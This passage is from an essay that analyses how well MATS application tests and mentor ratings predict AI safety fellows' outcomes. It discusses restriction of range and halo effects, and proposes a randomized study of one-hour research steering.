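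The analysis measures the link with the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen ranked applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unranked one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The taste test's AUC was 0.634, with a 95 percent range of 0.570 to 0.694. *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports average scores of 54.2 for ranked applicants and 50.4 for the others.

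Streams ranked 47 percent of the applicants with the top grade and 12 percent of those with the lowest. That difference looks larger than the AUC suggests because the comparison leaves out the middle grades, which most applicants received.

Mentors may also have used the test results when ranking applicants. Graders flagged 24 applicants for misusing AI tools on the test. These applicants' average score was almost the same as the average for the top grade, but streams ranked only three of them. According to the analysis, this suggests that streams looked beyond the scores, which would mean they had seen them. If so, the test predicted the rankings partly because it influenced them.

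MATS also asked applicants to put AI risks in order of importance, and scored how well each answer agreed with a reference ordering. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 3.8 percent of the lowest-scoring fifth of applicants and 15.1 percent of the highest. Among about 2,200 people, the score predicted whether a stream ranked an applicant with an AUC of 0.646, where 0.5 is chance. The number of AI safety courses, programs and organizations an applicant had been involved with barely predicted this (AUC 0.525).

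The ordering question takes little effort to ask and seems useful for screening applicants, but agreement with the reference might only mean that an applicant has read the same writers as whoever wrote it. Someone who disagrees might have a good reason. Agreement also doesn't guarantee a relevant project, since an applicant could fully agree that deception is a serious threat and then propose to raise a probe's score on a truthfulness dataset by half a point.

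Both measures predict which applicants mentors want, but neither has yet predicted whether a person chooses better research questions. Mentors hadn't evaluated the summer 2026 fellows when the analysis appeared.

### Restricted range and halo effects

A test that is useful for choosing among applicants can still seem useless when judged only on the people it helped admit, an effect statisticians call restriction of range. MATS says it accepts about 4 to 7 percent of applicants, so the correlations above leave out nearly everyone who would have written a very poor research plan.

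The effect can be large. Suppose plan quality and research quality have a correlation r among all applicants, and admission shrinks the spread of plan quality to a fraction u of what it was. In the simplest case, the correlation among fellows becomes

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the correlation among all applicants (r) is 0.5 and the spread among those accepted is half the spread among all applicants (u = 0.5), the correlation among those accepted (r′) is about 0.28. Nobody knows u for research plans, because rejected applicants don't write them. Restriction of range is therefore a reason to interpret a low correlation cautiously, but it isn't evidence that the true correlation is high.

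MATS's coding test may be an example. In winter 2023–24, 40 percent of accepted fellows had a perfect score, compared with 15 percent of applicants. *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* reports that in three later cohorts the test predicted admission fairly well, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78, but scores had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings of the people admitted. It concludes that MATS should rely on the test less. That may well be right, but the correlation could also be low because most applicants who would have struggled with the coding were not admitted.

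Another problem is that the mentors' ratings of different qualities were correlated. In the later cohorts, the overall rating was the average of four ratings, for domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The analysis found that a single component explained 60 to 70 percent of the variance in the four ratings. If every pair of ratings were equally correlated, the correlation would be between about 0.47 and 0.6.

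The analysis attributes this to a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of someone affects every specific rating. A mentor who enjoys working with a fellow might give an 8 for everything. The four qualities might also actually be correlated, and a single rater's scores can't show which explanation is right. Having different people rate different qualities would help.

None of the four ratings covers the choice of problem. Mentors who assigned or shaped the project would also find it hard to judge that choice impartially, because it was partly their own.

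Applications don't predict mentors' ratings of fellows very well. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that the features it used explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variance in three cohorts. It suggests that much of the rest depends on what happens after admission, such as the project and how well mentor and fellow suit each other. If so, steering could matter a lot. But inconsistent ratings would also leave a lot of variance unexplained, and the percentages are unreliable because each regression included only 55 to 67 people.

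### An irrelevant project with good results

A fellow who spent twelve weeks on the truthfulness dataset could do well on most of these measures. Their mentor might rate their technical skill and execution highly, and the fellow might publish a paper, feel that their research taste had improved, and get a job in the field. An overly grand project would be more likely to show up in these measures, because its author would have little to publish.

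Rocket and colleagues noticed that the number of fellows who named their publication record as an obstacle fell during the winter program, whereas it had risen during the previous summer. They took this to mean that the winter fellows had concentrated on publishable projects instead of switching repeatedly. But by Wentworth's measure, switching can be a sign of progress, so a program could improve its publication record by discouraging the reconsideration that good steering is supposed to produce.

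People want steering to produce better questions and, eventually, to lower risk from AI. Nobody can measure how much one fellow's project lowers that risk, but researchers can compare questions before anyone knows the answers, if judges agree on which are better.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how far experienced AI safety researchers agree by asking them to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53 percent of the time, little better than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement rose to 68 percent for the revised preferences they held with strong confidence, and reached 77 percent on a set of 92 pairs of proposals chosen partly because the scores were far apart.

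Some of the disagreements came from misreading a proposal, which discussion can fix, and others were about whether a technique would work. The best AI model agreed with the researchers' choices on those 92 pairs only 60 percent of the time, so a study of steering would still need human judges.

### A feasible study

The simplest useful study would test one hour of steering on people MATS rejects. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the applicants had applied before. Many of those rejected are therefore probably still interested and would welcome help.

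Each of 300 volunteers would write a one-page proposal for a twelve-week project. A random half would spend an hour with an experienced researcher, who would ask what the first experiment is, what result would end the project, and who would act on the answer. The other half would spend an hour discussing careers, so that both groups got some attention and encouragement. A week later, everyone would submit a revised or new proposal in the same format.

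The organizers would match each steered volunteer with an unsteered one whose original proposal was about as good, making 150 pairs. Judges would compare the revised proposals in each pair without knowing which volunteer had been steered. Some would apply only the first-step test and others only the decision test, so that a judge's opinion on one wouldn't influence the result of the other. The judges should hold varied views about alignment, and none should have done any of the steering. Otherwise, the steered proposals could win just by sounding like the researchers who gave the advice.

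The discussion stage in Baig and colleagues' study would make a large difference here. Suppose that each pair has a better proposal, and that every judge independently picks it with probability c. Two judges then agree with probability

c² + (1 − c)²

Agreement of 53 percent without discussion corresponds to a probability c of about 0.62 that a judge picks the better proposal, and agreement of 68 percent with discussion corresponds to 0.80. Suppose steering produces the better proposal in 70 percent of pairs. Judges would then pick the steered proposal with probability 0.7c + 0.3(1 − c), which is 0.55 without discussion and 0.62 with it. A study with 150 pairs would detect a preference of 0.55 only about one time in five, and a preference of 0.62 more than four times in five.

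These figures are rough, and the 68 percent applies only to judgments that researchers held strongly. Some pairs would drop out for lack of a confident judgment, so the study should probably start with more than 300 people.

The steering would take 150 hours, and judging would take another 300 if two judges each spent half an hour on every pair for each of the two questions. That total of 450 hours is a lot of experienced researchers' time, but mentoring already takes much more. Mentors in winter 2023–24 spent about two hours a week on the median fellow, and at that rate a twelve-week program with 120 fellows uses nearly 2,900 hours.

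Better proposals might still lead nowhere, so three months later the organizers could ask everyone whether they had run the first experiment and what they had learned. They could also send any results to the people named in each proposal and ask those people what they would now do differently. The comparison should include everyone assigned to each group, even those who gave up, since steering might work partly by persuading people to abandon a poor project.

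If the steered proposals won no more than half the time, one hour of advice would look ineffective, but twelve weeks with a mentor might still help. To test that, MATS could draw lots for the last few places among applicants whom mentors rate about equally, then follow those who got in and those who didn't. Comparing fellows with everyone who narrowly missed a place would be easier but less reliable, because mentors may have had good reasons for preferring the people they chose. With only a few places per program, the lottery would need several cohorts to produce an answer. It would measure the combined effect of mentoring, a stipend, housing and the company of other fellows, so MATS would still need the smaller study to find out whether advice about the project made the difference.
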